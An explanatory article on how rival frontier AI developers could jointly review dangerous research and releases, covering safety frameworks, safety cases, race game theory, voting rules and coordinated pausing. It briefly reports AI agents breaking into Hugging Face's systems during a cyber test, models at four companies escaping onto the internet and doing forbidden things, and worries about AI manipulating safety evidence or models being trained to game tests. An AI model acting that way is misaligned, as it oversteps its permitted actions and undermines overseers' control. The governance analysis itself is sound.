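# Shared Review Bodies for Frontier AI Developers: Joint Decisions on Dangerous Research and Releases

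## What is a shared review body for AI developers?

A shared review body is an organisation through which several competing AI developers jointly examine decisions about dangerous research, training or releases. In late 2026, each developer still made these decisions alone, under rules it had written and could rewrite. A shared body would move some of that work outside the individual company. Its role could range from passing on warnings to making the final decision on whether to release a model.

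The decisions belong to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) restricts the term to organisations that design and train complete systems, which excludes the far larger number of firms that build products on someone else's model. Few companies qualify. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies with a published safety policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

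These companies would bring questions of catastrophic risk to a shared body, but there is no single agreed threshold for it. Buhl and colleagues define it as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, suggest a much lower threshold of 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses from an incident. The two definitions differ at least tenfold in deaths and a hundredfold in money, so a shared body would have to choose a figure before it could know which projects to review. Legal terms also vary, with California referring to catastrophic risk and the European Union to systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both. There is more agreement about the sources of danger. The threats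 that METR found most often in company policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI development by doing expert research themselves.

### How developers decide today

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The first one appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. In most of them, the developer names a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and promises certain protections once a model reaches it. Some protections are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief with enough computing power could use to run the model. Others restrict what users can get the model to do. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for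 halting a release, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this pattern. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

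On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In an assessment directed by experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

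The safeguards that followed covered both parts of the rule, release and development. For release, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. In a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and other layers of protection were meant to catch the rest. For development, the company had already begun to tighten its rules in August, when it first suspected that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that watch Astra whenever it uses tools. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

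All of this happened inside OpenAI. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public release, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the outcome. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged the safeguards sufficient. By August it was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Such rules do sometimes constrain the company, which paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and later held back a successor model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. But in the process OpenAI describes, no other developer has a say in whether a pause is long enough.

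*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause, and left unclear who held a veto. The scores are weak evidence about how careful any company is in practice, because they are based on documents rather than conduct, and the documents have changed since. They are better evidence that an outsider could not have predicted a company's decision from its framework. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

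### The safety case

A framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of traditional safety rules in industries such as energy and transport objected at the time that a company could follow every design rule without asking whether the whole installation was safe. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, because reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

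Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and they sketch one for a current AI model. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below limits that experts have set. The evidence is test results and reports from people who tried to misuse the model. The scope includes a margin for a year of improvement in how people use the model, and the developer must write a new case once users exceed that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

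Normally the developer writes the safety case, a separate reviewer checks it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. A shared body could be the reviewer or the decision-maker. It would inherit the method's strengths and weaknesses. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and check. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of their effect, though most practitioners think they work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI as nascent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an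 "aspirational north star".

### Which decisions could a shared body review?

The earliest decision is whether to start a dangerous experiment, since the experiment can itself cause an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. Wasil and colleagues advise researchers to send a review board a short proposal before the work begins, because restrictions are more burdensome once a paper or a model exists.

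The next stage is training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, once it had put new security requirements in place. A shared body could judge whether such requirements are good enough. The company also decides whether to let its own staff use a trained model, which usually happens before anyone else gets it. Outsiders see little of this internal use. The process in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the California and EU rules, covers models in internal use only in some cases.

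Publishing research is a separate decision, because a method can be dangerous even if no model is released with it. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the 2022 Chinchilla paper on how performance grows with model size and data, which may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. A company can publish withheld research later, but it cannot undo publication. Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone either, because the company has no control over the copies people make. If customers can reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and cut off access.

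The workload need not be enormous. Based on 2022 publication rates, Wasil and colleagues expected a board at one company to fully review between three and ten major publication and model-sharing decisions. A shared body would also have to review experiments, training runs and internal use, and do all of this for every member company.

### Five functions

A shared body can play five roles in these decisions: sharing information, setting common standards, joint testing, advisory review and binding review. Each role takes more authority from the developer than the one before. One organisation may play several of them.

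Sharing information requires the least commitment from members. If one developer finds that its model behaves dangerously in certain settings, announcing this publicly might help an attacker, but telling a vetted group of other developers lets them check their own models. Companies in other sectors do this through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which pass warnings about cyber threats among their members. Members who receive a warning don't have to act on it. A coordinated pause is a much larger commitment, because members agree to stop specified work when one of them finds a dangerous capability.

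Setting common standards means agreeing on how to measure a danger or on what protection it requires. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do things it would normally refuse. Two companies using that system could agree that a jailbreak was severe, but each would still decide for itself whether to delay a release over it.

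In joint testing, the developer lets others examine the model itself. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's digest *AI Round-Up* (2026). This is a real concession, because rivals handle an unreleased product and may find things the developer would have preferred not to know. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

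Advisory reviewers judge a particular project, but the developer may ignore their verdict. The most detailed model is the Catastrophic Risk Review Board proposed by Wasil and colleagues. Its members come from a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. They skim a proposed paper and approve it if it is plainly harmless. Otherwise, they read it in full and advise the company's leaders to publish it, withhold it, or publish it with some details removed. The board is designed for a single company, and Wasil and colleagues worry that members might fear retaliation for opposing something their bosses want. Reviewers from other companies would have less reason to fear those bosses, but their commercial interest in the decision would be another source of bias.

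Under binding review, a developer must follow the verdict, either because it has agreed to or because the law requires it. For example, several developers might sign a contract that bars each of them from resuming a paused training run until the board accepts its safety case. OpenAI has endorsed the paperwork such a rule would require, but that does not mean it has endorsed giving an outside body the power to reject that paperwork.

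The order reflects how much each function constrains a company on its own, and outside pressure can change it. For example, a common standard will constrain a company more than advice does if a legislature writes the standard into law.

"Interlab review board" is a natural name, though not a settled one, for a body that does advisory or binding review rather than only setting general standards or passing on warnings. Wasil and colleagues mention "an interlab Catastrophic Risk Review Board" once, in their conclusion, as an idea for future work. In the meantime, they recommend that each company set up its own board.

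### What a shared body is not

A company's internal safety board, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews that company's projects and reports to its leaders. Inviting outsiders does not change this. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg), but the council advises only OpenAI.

An outside auditor is more independent, but one hired by a single company sees only that company's systems, on terms the company has accepted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that third-party evaluators have permanent access to developers to verify their safety measures. Such access would allow close scrutiny, but it would not by itself make the review shared. The distinction would be less clear if several developers hired the same evaluators on common terms and let them compare results,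 because that would amount to joint testing.

A government regulator gets its power from statute and can bind companies that never volunteered. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to create one. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes a planned regulator that would enforce duties on every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with "significant penalties" for non-compliance. The government had not yet published draft legislation. A self-regulatory organisation falls between a regulator and a voluntary club. An industry runs or funds it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without government supervision. The best-known example is FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. FINRA is reportedly the model for the Standards Authority for Frontier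 AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

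## Why would rival developers review decisions together?

A developer that joins a shared review body gives up time and some control over its own products. Two problems could make this worthwhile. A developer that reviews its work carefully may fall behind one that doesn't. And even developers with no wish to race can release something harmful if each relies only on its own judgement.

### The race between two developers

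Suppose that developers A and B must each decide whether to put a new model through a demanding review or skip it. They compete for a market worth 10 units and split it equally if they make the same choice. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. Skipping also creates a risk of a catastrophe that hurts both companies. The risk is 10% if one of them skips and 15% if both do, since the second would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes. If a catastrophe would cost each company 20 units, these are their expected results, with A's first:

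| Catastrophe costs each company 20 | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A skips | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to review their decisions or skip review. If B reviews, A's payoff is 6 for skipping and 5 for reviewing. If B skips, A gets 2 for skipping and nothing for reviewing. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each, though both would have gotten 5 by reviewing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, told the industry at the time that it had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

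The result changes if a catastrophe would cost each company 40 units:

| Catastrophe costs each company 40 | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| A skips | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A does better by reviewing if B reviews (5 against 4), but still does better by skipping if B skips (−1 against −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company is willing to review if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

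Skipping review gains A 3 units of the market. It also adds 10% of the catastrophe loss to A's expected losses if B reviews, but only 5% if B skips. Skipping is therefore always the better choice when the loss is below 30 units, and reviewing is always better above 60. In between, each company's best choice is to copy the other. A shared body's job would therefore depend on the size of the loss. Between 30 and 60 units, it might only need to show each member that the others are reviewing. Below 30, that evidence wouldn't be enough, and the body would need to penalize skipping. With a loss of 20, a penalty of more than 2 units would make reviewing the better choice whatever the other company does.

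Nobody knows the real values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents a similar table, warns readers to trust only the ordering of the outcomes. It also argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest once the risks are counted properly, which would put the true loss well above the range where skipping is always the better choice. But a company weighs only its own losses, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. The company's own losses also stop at bankruptcy, however large the harm. Two companies could therefore be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger to everyone else is enormous.

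More elaborate models show a similar pattern. Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their result, the firms race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that help rivals cooperate, each of which corresponds to something in the tables. Companies cooperate more easily if they trust each other to do so, if both gain a lot from it, if a company that cooperates alone loses little, if a company that cheats gains little, and if both lose heavily when neither cooperates. The researchers, then at OpenAI, suggested opening AI development to more oversight as one way to improve these conditions. They also admitted that the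 race might be weaker than they assumed, because companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, a company gains less than 3 units by skipping, and the dilemma is weaker.

### How much safety does a race remove?

A developer can also do only part of a review. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting each team choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes a team slower. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers each get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

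Suppose all the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it accepts defeat, where e is the level of enmity. It will cut safety and win whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With a gap of 0.2, that limit is 0.4 when enmity is 0.5 and 0.2 when enmity is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the outcome as a race to the bottom on safety.

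In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and his co-authors find that extra teams can raise the danger. More surprisingly, so can information, because a team that knows how close its rivals are also knows how much safety it must give up to beat them. This is a concern for a review body, whose members would learn about each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh reached almost the opposite conclusion, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, whereas firms that choose their pace over time can respond to what they see. On either view, a review body has good reason to show members that a rival's safety work is real, and less reason to show them how capable the rival's model is.

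In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They based their choices partly on the opponent's previous move and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. This supports the idea that caution depends on what rivals do, though players in a simplified game are only a rough guide to how company boards behave.

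### The unilateralist's curse

Separate decisions can cause harm even without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which all members want what is best for everyone and any one of them can take an action that affects the rest. If each follows its own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, because the member who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

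Suppose five developers have each discovered the same dangerous method and must decide whether to publish it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten developers, it is 65%. The problem is worst for releases that nobody can reverse. It arises only if several developers face the same choice at about the same time, which is plausible because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

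Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. People might instead pool their evidence before deciding, or defer to a group or institution. A shared review body could make either practice routine.

The principle can block valuable actions that begin with one person ignoring everyone else. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a good reason to apply it only to decisions where a single mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, and to let developers decide everything else alone.

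### Comparing voting rules

Suppose instead that the five developers vote on each release. Each has a 10% chance of judging a harmful release safe and a 10% chance of judging a harmless one dangerous. If their errors are independent, a majority wrongly approves a harmful release only 0.9% of the time, because at least three developers have to make the same mistake.

That independence matters a great deal. Suppose all five rely on a shared judgement half the time and judge separately the other half, and the shared judgement is wrong 10% of the time. A majority then approves a harmful release 5.4% of the time. Five of those 5.4 percentage points come from the shared judgement, which a vote can't correct because all five make the same mistake.

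| Approvals needed | Harmful release approved, independent errors | Harmful release approved, judgement shared half the time | Harmless release blocked, independent errors | Harmless release blocked, judgement shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (each acts alone) | 41% | 25% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Three (majority) | 0.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Four | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Five (each has a veto) | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% | 25% |

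Giving every member a veto reverses the original problem, because one mistaken member can now stop everyone. If members' errors are independent, the veto stops nearly every harmful release but also blocks 41% of harmless ones. When members often share a judgement, replacing a majority vote with a veto lowers wrongful approvals only from 5.4% to 5.0%, while raising wrongful refusals from 5.4% to 25%.

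The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release something harmful than to block something harmless. If harmful and harmless proposals are equally common, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than nine times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if it does more than 729 times as much. Both figures rise if most proposals are harmless, as they probably are. A ratio of nine is easy to believe when a mistake could kill thousands of people, especially since a developer can fix a rejected proposal and submit it again. The case for giving every developer a veto is much weaker. These calculations also assume honest voting, and a developer with a veto over a rival's product would have a commercial reason to use it.

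### Why developers are likely to make the same mistakes

The 10% error rate and the half-shared judgement are assumptions, and nobody has good measurements of either. But there are several reasons to expect developers' errors to overlap. One is that many of their safety frameworks draw on the same source. Anthropic published the first, and Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, many modelled on it. A danger that Anthropic's framework left out could easily be missing from those too.

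Developers also depend on the same immature science of testing. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests available, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous. Four other companies looking at similar evidence would face the same uncertainty, and commercial pressure would push all of them towards concluding that the risk was low.

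AI may become another source of shared error. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. If several developers used the same system, or systems with similar flaws, a vote among the developers would offer little protection.

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Some of the models got onto the internet and broke into websites. Similar failures at four companies suggest a common weakness in how they contain models, but these incidents don't show how often the companies would misjudge the same release. A review body worried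 about shared misjudgments would gain more from reviewers who use different methods than from a stricter voting rule.

### Do promises made alone last?

If the race argument is right, a developer that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do will face pressure to drop the promise. The best-known test of this prediction is Anthropic's commitment to pause training. In its 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress got ahead of its safety procedures.

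The promise always had exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further and let Anthropic lower its protections if any competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general commitment to pause. It divided its safety measures into those it would take regardless of what other companies did and those it recommended for the whole industry but said it could not commit to following alone. Its main argument was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had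 not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were too ambiguous and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed for more capable models. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

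Williams and Freund, who study AI policy, accepted that the collective problem was real but objected to the change for several reasons. They argued that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so will damage its reputation less. A real pause would also have been a strong warning to governments. The company had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, which made its new promises harder to trust, and other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety, and should have campaigned harder for regulation if it believed only collective action would work.

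Their view became more favourable. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, and it had promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only inside the company. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old rules had also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since this could trigger a costly delay.

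Anthropic's new policy still includes promises to delay models powerful enough to double the speed of AI progress, but these promises depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay such a model if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such a case, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It has made no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival. This is very close to the assurance game, in which each company will review if it is confident that the others are doing so. Anthropic would need someone to give it that confidence. The company says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, with independent bodies doing this voluntarily until governments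 act.

Later events complicate the claim that companies won't hold back alone. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause when its policy didn't require it to. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help research their successors. Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days before the announcement. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak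 evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors objected to the delay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such examples can start a "Race to the Top". He encourages job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he doesn't claim that it is enough. He also rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that testing and auditing will have much effect without a way to compel companies to act on the results, and quotes Amodei's view that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

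Anthropic kept its existing protections and chose to accept a delay of several weeks, so the record does not support the claim that promises made alone do not last. But before any rival had forced a decision, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop for as long as safety required while others carried on. The November delay doesn't restore that promise. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

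## What designs have been proposed?

Proposals to move such decisions beyond a single company go back at least to April 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

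A rival that believed this promise would have less reason to hurry. But the promise doesn't create shared review, because OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and that project would not have to show anyone its work. The promise also takes effect too late for most of the decisions a review body would handle, since a model can be dangerous to train or release well before anyone is close to AGI.

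### Early ideas for review by rivals

One proposal is that AI companies should let researchers from other companies scrutinise powerful models before deployment. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) included this as an optional item in a survey on 50 safety practices. The survey was sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of the 39 who responded to this item, 23 agreed, 6 disagreed, 3 were neutral and 7 didn't know. Its average rating was 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, the third lowest in the survey.

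Nearly all of these experts supported some forms of outside scrutiny. Fifty of the 51 wanted third-party audits before deployment, and 35 of 38 wanted companies to share information about security threats. Support was weaker for giving rivals a role. The least popular item was telling other companies before deploying a powerful model, which 16 of 38 supported. Respondents who worked at AI companies were more favourable to scrutiny by rivals (1.2) than those from universities (0.3) or civil society (0.2), but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey did not ask for reasons. It also did not ask whether rivals should be able to block a release, so it is only indirect evidence about a board with that power.

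Wasil and colleagues designed a review board for a single company but thought an outside organisation might one day manage it. They left each company to decide whether the board's verdicts would bind its leaders. Their paper also includes two tools that a shared body could use. One is a questionnaire for researchers who want to publish a finding or share a model. One question is whether the same work from a rival would have helped their own company build AGI or pushed it to move faster. If so, publishing their work would probably have the same effect on other companies.

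The other tool is a private archive for dangerous findings. Researchers write up a discovery, add a secure timestamp and store it encrypted. They publish it once another team releases something similar, or after a set period if nobody does. The timestamp shows who was first, which weakens the incentive to publish early for credit. But somebody has to decide whether two findings are similar enough, and a company can't compare its archived paper with one that a rival is also hiding. A shared body could compare them if both companies trusted it with their papers.

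### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out what several developers should do if one of them discovers a dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and withholds related research.
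3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. An auditor may help.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public. That condition could keep out a company whose strategy depends on releasing weights. They leave open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. A broad definition of similarity might halt most frontier work after one bad result, while a narrow one might let a rival continue with almost the same model.

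The five steps don't say who is in charge. Alaga and Schuett compare four versions that give the main jobs to different people:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
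| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing required by law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Voluntary pausing was closest to what companies already did in 2023. Under this design, companies would publish their test results before a release, early enough for outside researchers to raise concerns. Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to this one, because a company under commercial pressure could ignore the concerns or choose tests its model was sure to pass.

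The 2023 paper "Coordinated Pausing" proposes a pausing agreement, a contract between developers with financial penalties. An independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, would settle disputes. Alternatively, each company could make its promise to an industry body as a condition of membership. The paper suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. But it says that developers probably would not sign a binding contract, and that a company that did could break it and pay the penalty.

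With a mutual auditor, each developer would sign an agreement with the same outside organisation, which could test all their frontier models, warn the other developers of a failure and decide when everyone could resume. Alaga and Schuett thought this version came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. It also fits the survey, in which 47 of 51 experts said that a company should pause development if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and nearly all supported outside audits. The main obstacle is that companies would give one organisation the power to cost them millions or even billions of dollars. They could use several auditors instead, but the auditors might disagree about what was dangerous, and a company that was behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

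Alaga and Schuett want the law to eventually require pauses, because only this version gives a democratically accountable body a say. They warn that legislation is slow, companies would lobby to weaken it, and a regulator might avoid enforcing it.

They raise many objections to their own scheme. Some concern competition law and the difficulty of enforcing a promise. Others would remain even if every company obeyed:

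- **False alarms:** If developers pause and nothing bad happens, people may take later warnings less seriously.
- **Misuse by the leader:** A company that is ahead could trigger a pause dishonestly to slow its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing and protection for whistleblowers as safeguards.
- **Gaming the tests:** A developer could train a model to pass a particular test without making it safe. Secret test questions would make this harder.
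- **Testing the wrong version:** A company might change a model after its evaluation. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators tested in 2023 was not the one OpenAI released.
- **A jump after the pause:** Researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller models and then apply all the improvements at once when large training runs resumed.
- **Lost ground to China:** A pause in the United States could let Chinese companies catch up. Alaga and Schuett thought this fear was exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That reason has aged badly, since several of them now compete in exactly this area.

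The risk of false alarms is a reason to keep pauses rare, and a possible jump in capabilities and lost ground to China are reasons to keep them short. Pauses triggered dishonestly, gamed tests and altered models are reasons to choose the evaluator carefully and let it check the version a company actually releases. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the benefits are also untested. They expect a pause to stop developers from scaling up a dangerous model and give researchers time to study it, but they had no example of a coordinated pause to learn from.

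### An international evaluation consortium

A mutual auditor would need enough staff and expertise to assess every kind of danger. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the work among several evaluators, coordinated by a central organisation. This consortium would include developers and independent evaluators as members, and it would advise governments. One purpose is to simplify communication. If twelve developers, six evaluators and five governments each dealt directly with everyone outside their own group, they would have to maintain 162 relationships, compared with 23 if each dealt only with the consortium.

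A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. The consortium would classify the planned model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by how much computing power its training would use. Evaluators would test a frontier model repeatedly during training and look for dangers that nobody had predicted. A fringe model, closer in scale to an earlier generation, would have to pass equally strict tests, but evaluators would not need to search as hard for new dangers. As developers trained larger models, those once at the frontier would be reclassified as fringe, which would free the best evaluators to work on the newest systems.

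Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that the consortium choose the evaluators, so that a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Each evaluator would need accreditation for a particular kind of risk, and would write a report recommending that the consortium approve or reject the model. They also consider hiding the evaluators' identities from the developer, so that evaluators could reject a model without fear of losing future work, but concede that this may be unrealistic because most experts in the field know each other. They suggest fixed prices for evaluations, to keep evaluators from concentrating on the most profitable kinds and neglecting other dangers, though they acknowledge that this might require an exception to competition law.

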